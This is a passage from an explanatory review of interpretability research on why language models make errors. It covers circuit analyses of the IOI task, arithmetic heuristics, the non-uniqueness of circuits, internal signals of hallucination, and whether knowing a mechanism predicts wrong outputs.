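But if near-ties caused the gap, the circuit should also flip close calls that the model gets right. Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 IOI errors with correct prompts on which the model's preferred answer had the same lead to within 0.1 logits. On these pairs, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the model's right answers and 14.8% of its wrong ones, so near-ties explain very little of its gap. For EAP-IG, the pairing reduced the gap from 57 percentage points to 40.

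The objection is much stronger for ARC. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its errors. But it agreed on only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors, so its apparent weakness on errors was a weakness on close calls. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points between right answers and errors remained at three of the circuit sizes after matching for closeness.

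The lopsided result on IOI makes sense if the manual circuit leaves out many influences that push towards one name or the other. On most prompts, these influences don't change the answer. The errors are the prompts on which all the model's influences added up to the wrong name, so removing some of those influences tends to change the answer to the right name.

### Restoring what the IOI circuit leaves out

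Zhang and colleagues then looked for the omitted influences. Starting from the manual circuit, they used gradients to pick out promising attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, such as the object or the recipient's name, then tested them by restoring their outputs. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised added components and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

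The final extension added 63 head-position pairs to the original 26. On 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 errors, it raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. It recovered 137 errors and lost 106 right answers. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, which exceeds the limit the researchers had set.

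Two controls make the result more convincing. Restoring any 63 components makes a circuit more like the full network, so Zhang and colleagues built random extensions with a similar structure. These matched between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. A circuit could also match more errors simply by predicting the repeated name more often. When the researchers added a constant bonus for that name to the manual circuit, chosen to reduce agreement on correct answers by the same amount, the circuit matched only 20.4% of the errors.

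However, the extended circuit has more than three times as many parts as the original and still leaves a quarter of the errors unexplained.

### How the wrong name wins

Tracing the 137 recovered errors requires a little more detail about attention. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The S-Inhibition Heads adjust the Name Movers' queries to steer where they attend. The manual circuit also contains Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

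**The object changes the query.** In one of the failed prompts, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The answer should be "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. The restored heads pass information about the object to the S-Inhibition Heads, which changes the signal those heads send to the Name Movers. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues patched only this change in the signal into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

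The researchers tested the object's role by changing what the restored heads retrieved from its position. The circuit still ran on the original sentence with the same attention weights, but these heads received what they would have retrieved if the object had been "snack". This brought back the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads at their old values, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition Heads, but in the other 39 cases the swap worked without any change in their outputs.

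This fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that most of their IOI failures involved "the keys". It doesn't show which property of a bone or a set of keys matters. Since "snack" was the only replacement, the experiment also can't show whether "bone" is unusually harmful or "snack" unusually helpful.

The extension also restores five first-layer heads at the position of the correct name. These heads and later MLPs alter the key that the Name Movers use to find that name. In a prompt whose answer should be "Katie", the ordinary Name Movers then retrieve "Katie" less and a Negative Name Mover retrieves it more, and both changes push the model towards the wrong answer, "Vanessa". Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at other positions reproduced none.

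Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors appear in both groups. For those prompts, either change alone is enough to make the reduced circuit give the wrong answer, so the mistake may have no single cause. The patches also copy activity from one ablated network into another, which, like any such edit, risks producing unnatural states. They are good evidence about how the two circuits differ, but somewhat weaker evidence about the full model.

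### Was the circuit ever supposed to explain mistakes?

One could argue that the manual circuit isn't wrong to leave out the causes of errors, because Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name. The case study partly supports this argument. In most of the traced errors, the Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads do the jobs the circuit assigns to them, but with altered inputs. The manual circuit would help someone investigate such an error, as long as they didn't expect to find the cause inside it.

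The defence works less well for the automated circuits, because the search was meant to find circuits that match the model's outputs, right or wrong. The defence also implies that a faithfulness score computed mostly or entirely on successes measures how well the circuit accounts for the ability, so we can't read 0.96 as "explains 96% of what the model does".

Even high error agreement would not show that a circuit explains the model's mistakes. The full network agrees with itself on every error, so error agreement means little unless we also know the circuit's size. Adjusting the outputs can also raise error agreement without identifying any mechanism. Zhang and colleagues fitted a constant bonus or penalty for each answer letter to the outputs of a circuit for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC. On held-out questions, this raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to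 70.3%, although the circuit itself had not changed. They therefore treat reproducing an error as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it, and add interventions like the "snack" test to find out how the error arises.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Some circuit studies try to explain failures directly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the model relies on many neurons in the later MLPs rather than a step-by-step procedure like the one children learn at school. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and favours answers in that range. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many such neurons each add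 a little to it. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and report similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the performance, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a recognisable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts where that heuristic applied. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. All of this evidence, including the circuit's faithfulness of 0.96, comes from prompts that the model completes correctly.

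To explain the failures, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, not fewer as they had first suspected, but together these heuristics added slightly less to the right answer's score. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristics support the right answer too weakly, either because some neurons don't respond when they should or because they favour the right number too little.

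That plausibly explains why the model might not answer 158, but not why it gives a particular other number. If the active heuristics favour even numbers between 150 and 180, they raise the scores of 156 and 168 as much as that of 158, so something else must determine which of the three the model picks. Explaining a particular wrong answer would require measuring how much the same neurons add to its score. The observed difference is also small, and some shortfall in the right answer's score is expected whenever a model gets a sum wrong. The comparison adds evidence that part of the shortfall arises in these neurons.

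### Models that can add but don't check

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, explain a more regular kind of mistake. They gave four small language models a word problem with a worked solution and had them complete a statement about whether the solution was valid. If the solution says that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples, the two numbers conflict. If it instead concludes that she has 16 apples, the error is consistent, and a reader can notice it only by redoing the sum.

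The researchers identified their circuits using inconsistent errors that the models detected. These circuits contain what they call consistency heads, which attend strongly from one number to the other when the digits match. If the models rely on such heads, they should miss consistent errors, in which the two numbers match. Given pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified about 60% of the pairs correctly when the error was inconsistent, but only 12.4% when it was consistent. Yet all four models computed the sums with 100% accuracy.

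Two interventions support the account:

- **Changing the check.** On prompts with a consistent error, the researchers replaced the activity of six consistency heads with activity from a prompt where the numbers conflicted. The model then detected far more of the errors. They ran the same test on six randomly chosen heads as a control.
- **Supplying the sum.** A probe could read the correct sum from the model's activity only in the later layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. The researchers copied activity from layer 22 and added it in layer 1, which raised accuracy on consistent errors by about 81 points.

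The second intervention gives layer 1 a kind of input it never normally receives. It shows that the model can detect the error when activity from later layers is available early, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally fails because of the order of its layers. The models all had fewer than four billion weights and added only single-digit numbers, so the result may not carry over to larger models or harder problems.

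Still, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a circuit found entirely on successes to identify a class of failures. Their case seems to differ from IOI in the kind of mistake. A model that compares digits will accept a consistent error when the comparison works as usual, so explaining the comparison explains most of the error. On IOI, the usual mechanism gives the right name, and the mistake depends on something that interferes with that mechanism, which a circuit for the ability may leave out.

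### Why several circuits can fit the same answers

Even a circuit that matches every answer in a test may not be the only one to do so. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard workflow returns one circuit per task and so assumes, without stating it, that one mechanism carries out the task. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example where this goes wrong. A network receives *X*, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two units, *A* and *B*. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1:

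*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* OR *B*

If we set *B* to zero, the output is still *X*, so *A* alone is a perfect circuit. *B* alone is too, by the same test. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both are the same size. Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

Intervening on single units can resolve this case. If *X* is 1 and we force *A* to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of *B*, but the circuit containing only *A* predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such intervention.

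Real training produces much more ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers. On average, each of these circuits had more than 500 consistent interpretations of the logical steps its units carried out. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer possible explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny and XOR has only four basic input combinations, so the counts don't transfer to language models.

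In GPT-2, different circuits can also perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for an IOI circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges. Both circuits were 100% accurate and each used about 4% of the network's edges, but they shared only 96 edges out of 2,351, or 4.1%. On the docstring task, two circuits with 98.9% and 100% accuracy shared 11%. Twenty searches on IOI produced circuits with just 11 edges in common.

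Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once. Their accuracy tests don't fully establish this, because a search that rewards right answers might assemble a working circuit that the intact model hardly relies on. One of their own results suggests this possibility, since the search had less freedom in choosing a circuit when the circuit had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges when Edge Pruning had to match only the task's answers, and 34% when it had to match the model's whole output distribution.

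Circuits with different edges can still use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each circuit was for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, but some prompts used common tokens and others rare ones. The circuits looked specialised, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activity between common and rare tokens had little effect on the copying. The differences seem to come from the search, which picks among redundant edges. To show that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the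 circuits in those networks did differ in function.

Whether two circuits are rival explanations therefore depends on what they do when their parts take different values. In the network with *A* and *B*, suppose an unfamiliar input should count as 0, but *B* mistakenly turns on, so the network wrongly outputs 1. The circuit containing only *B* also outputs 1, while the one containing only *A* correctly outputs 0. The original tests could not have revealed this difference, since *A* and *B* were equal on every test input. An engineer who had settled on the circuit containing only *A* would not know that *B* needed fixing.

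## What happens inside a language model when it hallucinates?

When GPT-2 small copies "John" instead of "Mary", the right answer is in the prompt. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a politician has to produce its answer from its weights, which may not contain the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In a confabulation, the model gets the answer wrong however people phrase the question. In a semantic illusion, the model gets the answer wrong but answers correctly when someone rewords the question.

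Some researchers think hallucination has its own mechanism, or at least an internal signature that a detector could find. Others think the model recalls information in the usual way and the result happens to be false. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers studying different errors. When a model is asked about a person who wasn't in its training data, its internal activity reflects that the person is unfamiliar. But when it gets a fact about a familiar person wrong, its internal activity often looks much as it does when it is right.

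### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". The model has no information about any such athlete, but a sentence like this almost always continues with a sport, so training on ordinary text rewards a guess. Later training teaches the model to behave differently as a chat assistant. When the researchers asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. They then looked for what prevents the guess.

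In the graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because they get their input from features that are active on chat prompts in general. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

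The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to name a paper. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

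Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the default adds 5 to the "can't answer" features, and the model declines if their total is above 2. Recognising Jordan subtracts 8, so the model answers. Batson's name subtracts nothing, so the model declines. Karpathy's name subtracts 4, which leaves 1, so the model answers even though it has no paper to name. The model was correct to recognise Karpathy, since it does have information about him, but it can recognise a person without knowing the answer to a particular question about them.

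Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they activated the "known" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". When they strongly suppressed the "known" features on the Karpathy question, it eventually declined to answer.

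However, these interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which increases the risk of putting the model into unnatural states. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was also expected to make the model decline, but it didn't. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. The Karpathy case is therefore good evidence that recognising a name can lead to a hallucination, but not of how often this happens.

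The experiments also do more to explain why the model answered at all than why it chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model had begun to answer, it made a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field. That may well be right, but suppressing the "known" features tests only why the model didn't decline to answer.

### Known and unknown names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and they repeated the result in Llama 3.1 8B. Their search covered basketball players, films, cities and songs, and went as follows:

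1. They asked the model for several facts about each entity. They counted the entity as known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.
2. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names.
3. They gave each feature the lowest of its scores on the four types of entity, then chose the feature with the highest result. A feature that worked only for basketball players would therefore lose.
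4. They repeated the search in the opposite direction for a feature that responds to unknown names.

One of the resulting features is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A feature for misspellings might also respond to "Joordan". But the "unknown" features were active more often on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so odd spelling can't be the whole explanation.

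The researchers then added these directions to the activity of Gemma 2 2B's chat version. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly but could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The autoencoders came from the version of the model without chat training, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to a familiarity signal that was already there.

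The "unknown" direction also reduced how much later attention heads attended to the name. Some of these heads normally retrieve facts about the named entity, so the direction may affect what the model recalls as well as whether it answers.

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player. A comparable intervention failed to do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and features differ, and Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector at that point. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

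An entity can count as known in this study even if the model gets some facts about it wrong. The researchers therefore searched separately for features that predict a wrong answer, using only questions that the model did not decline. The best one they found in the chat version of Gemma 2B was active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It had an AUROC of 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing. The wrong answers included some about unfamiliar entities, so this feature may partly be measuring familiarity again.

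### False answers about familiar subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors about familiar subjects from errors about unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he lived in Chicago for many years and his name often appears with Chicago in text. The model may have learned that association and used it for the wrong question. If the model completes the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, with "Portland", it has no such association to use.

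They call the first error an associated hallucination, meaning that the false answer relies on something the model has learned to associate with the subject. The second is an unassociated hallucination, which doesn't rely on such an association. To tell them apart, they blocked attention to the subject's name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before the block, *P*, with those after it, *Q*. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

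JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *R*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *R*), where *R* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is based on it. JS is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. A wrong answer counts as associated if its JS is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

Llama 3 8B correctly completed 3,506 of 12,293 prompts based on facts from Wikidata, an open database. The rest produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. Mistral 7B's results were similar, with 3,354 correct completions, 1,284 associated hallucinations and 7,655 unassociated ones.

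These models recall a fact correctly in three main stages. Early layers add information about the subject at the position of its name, attention in the middle layers carries some of it to the end of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Cheang and colleagues disrupted these stages in Llama 3 8B, the effects on associated hallucinations closely resembled those on correct answers, while the effects on unassociated hallucinations were much weaker.

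The labelling method guarantees part of this result because it sorted the errors by how much they depend on attention to the name. The researchers acknowledge this and point to evidence from the other two stages, including the length (norm) of the vector that represents the subject. In the first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, the average length for associated hallucinations was 0.99 times that for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the ratio was 0.96 at the first layer and fell to about 0.95 in the middle layers. These differences are small, but they appear in nearly every layer.

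The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it, and an "unassociated" error can still depend on the subject to some extent. An answer can also depend on a name when the model knows nothing about the person, as when it guesses a Japanese birthplace just because the name is Japanese. Such guesses are probably not the main source of associated hallucinations, which made up only 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects (by Wikipedia page views) but 14% of its answers about the most popular, where 52% of answers were correct.

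The researchers then trained detectors to tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
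| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability was useless for detecting associated hallucinations, which means the models were about as confident in them as in correct answers. The first version of the paper concluded that language models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". A score of 0.69 is too high to support that conclusion, and the revised version claims only that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something.

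Cheang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of the unassociated cases, but only 28% of the associated ones and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it lacked information about the subject, and treated familiar subjects much the same whether its answer was true or false. Training on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for new ones to only 33%.

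An explanation of an associated hallucination can therefore be accurate without showing that the answer is false. For example, a researcher might trace "Chicago" from Obama's name through the middle layers to the output, and confirm each step by intervening on it. A true sentence about where Obama lived could have the same explanation. A more detailed trace might show that the word "born" had little influence, which would be a reason for suspicion. But an answer produced this way would still be correct for anyone who lived in the city of their birth, so the researcher has to check where Obama was born.

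### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, make a stronger claim for a distinct signature. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions from six models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For each neuron, they measured its share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons. The H-neurons are those the classifier counted towards "false", usually less than 0.1% of the total.

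The classifiers were right on 70% to 84% of trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They were also right on 66% to 76% of biomedical answers. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. For Mistral 7B, even a classifier that used random neurons reached 80.9% on these questions.

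Gao and colleagues tested what H-neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information in the prompt, drop correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to go along with the user rather than factual error as such. If so, H-neurons fit well with the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they would affect whether a model gives an answer it has no basis for, without necessarily representing whether that answer is true.

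Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task, using five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the kind of task it was trained on, and 0.563 when it was tested on a different kind. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

This result conflicts less with the H-neurons paper than it seems to. Only one of the six tasks was general trivia. The others included judging whether financial news was positive, whether an action was morally acceptable and whether computer code had a security flaw. A model that gets one of these wrong has made an error but hasn't invented a fact. The experiment shows that a detector of false trivia answers doesn't detect errors in general. It provides little evidence about whether such a detector works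 on other factual questions, and the biomedical result suggests that it does to some extent.

Some transferred classifiers did much worse than guessing, including one trained on code that had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons may predict errors in one area and correct answers in another. More simply, the classifier may have learned to detect which answer the model gave. If the model's mistakes are mostly "yes" answers on code but "no" answers on moral questions, a classifier that detects "yes" will predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions.

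The two papers also differ on whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour. Vaddi and Vaddi set the H-neurons' activity to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, not a statistically significant change. But they measured accuracy, while Gao and colleagues measured compliance. A neuron could make a model more likely to accept a false premise without affecting its answers to multiple-choice science questions, where it will give an answer in any case.

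### Do models represent that they don't know?

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that a model's internal activity reliably shows whether it knows an answer, even if its output doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up identifiers, so they knew exactly which facts the model had learned. For each identifier *i*, they averaged the model's final-layer activity over several ways of asking for the code, which gave a centre *m*ᵢ. A new question with activity *h* then has a margin

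*δ* = minᵢ ‖*h* − *m*ᵢ‖

which is the distance to the nearest memorised fact. For memorised identifiers the margin was below 32. For identifiers the model had never seen, it was above 104, although the model still confidently produced codes for them. A detector that used the spread of the output probabilities would have had to reject 99.5% of the correct answers to catch every invented code. The margin caught them all without rejecting any correct answers.

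This is strong evidence that the model processes memorised and unseen identifiers differently. The researchers' evidence from ordinary facts is much weaker. They asked the unmodified model 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, and the margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But they had computed the centres from the 149 questions the model answered correctly, so each correct answer had a centre built from the same fact and no wrong answer did. The margin could therefore score well even if the model represented nothing about its own knowledge. An ordinary probe, which doesn't have this advantage, scored 0.809. When the researchers used centres from capitals to judge answers about languages, the margin's score fell to 0.171.

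The margin is also unreliable for errors about things the model has learned. In another experiment, the prompt gave a different code from the one the model had memorised, which often led to wrong answers. The nearest centre was still that of the right identifier in 96% of these cases, so a small margin did not guarantee a correct answer. Liang and colleagues also say that the method does not extend to common misconceptions, because the model learns a misconception just as it learns a fact. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding about associated hallucinations, although the two papers' main claims seem opposed.

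The researchers also tested probes on confident wrong answers to trivia questions and got an AUROC of about 0.75. They infer that around 25% of these errors leave no internal trace, but that doesn't follow from the score. A probe that detected half of the errors perfectly and scored the other half at random would also have an AUROC of 0.75, so the share without a trace could be much larger.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) also found a strong signal for missing knowledge in newer models. Probes applied before the model had written any of its answer separated questions the model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. The subject's popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the unknown questions were not just those about obscure subjects, and a probe may also detect missing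 knowledge about fairly familiar ones. This is harder to reconcile with Cheang and colleagues' results, where popularity alone detected unassociated hallucinations with a score of 0.87. The test also left out questions that the model sometimes gets right, which may be the hardest to classify.

Studies that look for correctness itself in a model's activity find much less. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates right from wrong answers. The direction they found detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.693. In two of the small models they tested, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly unrelated. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on internal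 activity predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best prediction from the prompt alone. Within the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than that prediction.

The same paper argues that a model's internal activity must contain whatever determines whether it declines to answer or makes something up, because the model itself produces that behaviour. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent correctness, though it might. Training that rewarded correct answers and penalised confident errors could make an internal signal of correctness useful.

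A good test would compare right and wrong answers about the same person. If a model gets Obama's profession right and his birthplace wrong, its familiarity with his name can't explain any difference between the two answers. The questions would have to be matched too, since a probe might otherwise learn only that birthplaces are harder than professions. If a probe could still tell right answers from wrong ones, for people and questions it had not been trained on, that would be much better evidence that the model represents something about whether a particular answer is right.

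## Can knowing the mechanism predict which outputs will be wrong?

A hallucination detector can flag a false answer even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Researchers who understand the mechanism behind a failure should be able to go further and name new inputs that will cause it, before they see the model's answers.

Explaining a known error is much easier than predicting one, because nearly every prompt has something unusual about it inside the model. Suppose a network has 300 features, each of which is unusually active on 5% of prompts. On average, 15 of them will be unusually active on any given prompt, whether or not the model gets it right. A researcher who starts from a mistake can pick the most plausible of the 15 and use it to explain the error. Predicting errors on new prompts would expose a bad choice, because the feature would be just as active when the model is right.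 Researchers can also compare these predictions with those from methods that take less work, such as checking how probable the model's answer was.

A description of the mechanism is not enough to predict errors, though. The formula 5*x* − 6 predicts the squaring network's output of 24, but not that 24 is wrong. Researchers who don't have the right answers need a further assumption, usually that a model is more likely to be wrong when it isn't using the mechanism that produces its correct answers.

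### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turn this assumption into a test called counterfactual simulation. They applied it mainly to Llama 3 8B Instruct. For IOI, they assume an algorithm that works out whether the name that occurs only once comes first or second, then outputs the name in that place. "First" or "second" is the value of a causal variable, an intermediate result that determines the answer. The test goes as follows:

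1. Take ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. Use DAS to find the directions in the model's activity that carry this value.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, note its answer and save its activity along those directions.
3. Run the model on one of the verified prompts from step 1, but replace its activity along those directions with the saved activity.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm gives for the transplanted value.
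5. Repeat this with *k* verified prompts. The score is the share on which the answer followed:

score = (1/*k*) Σ 1[ answer after the transplant = answer the algorithm predicts ]

Suppose the new prompt is about two Chinese poets, and the model names the first. We copy the saved activity into the model's run on "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is the second name, "John". If the activity clearly encodes "first", the model should now answer "Mary". If it still answers "John", the model probably reached its answer about the poets in some other way, and the method predicts that this answer is wrong.

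Huang and colleagues altered the prompts in ways that should not matter to the task, and chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy. They define "out-of-distribution" for these prompts relative to the task's mechanism, because the training data are often unavailable. Each test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for five of the ten tests. The confidence column uses the best of four measures of the probability of the model's answer. The probe predicts correctness from the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

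| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price lies between two limits, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming a city's country, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
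| Obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was small in the last two rows, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. For the exam questions, they know roughly how a model keeps track of the position of the option it will choose, but not how it solves a problem in algebra or international law. On the unaltered exam questions, the simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence, which scored 0.810.

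Knowing the mechanism helps most in predicting errors when the alteration lowers accuracy most. When the example cities in the prompt were all in Vietnam, the model's accuracy at naming countries barely changed (90% to 89%), and confidence predicted errors as well as the simulation did. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The simulation still scored 0.931 at predicting errors, while the best confidence measure fell from 0.933 to 0.739.

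Grant and colleagues warned that patching can put a model into unnatural states. This is less of a worry here than in a study that only explains known errors, because a mechanism that existed only in patched runs would be unlikely to predict mistakes in unpatched ones.

The more serious limitation is that the method can miss errors produced by the usual mechanism. Suppose the poets' prompt produces a clear "second" when the right value is "first", and the model gives the second name. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value in step 4 to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. If it comes from the model's answer, the transplant works perfectly and the method predicts that the wrong answer is right. If it comes from the prompt, the researchers have already solved the task, because the position of the unrepeated name gives the right answer. In practice, the test therefore detects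 answers that the model reached without using the mechanism in the usual way. The high scores suggest that most errors in these tests were of that kind. Obama's birthplace would be a harder case, since a model that clearly recalls "Chicago" and then outputs it would pass the test.

In the experiments, some directions in earlier layers strongly influenced the output but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables these directions represent easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so the failure must happen later.

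In a check on Llama 2 13B with unaltered prompts about cities, the simulation scored 0.877 and confidence scored at most 0.649. The researchers did not run the simulation on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computing it would require, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on today's much larger models.

### Recognising wrong reasoning steps from their graphs

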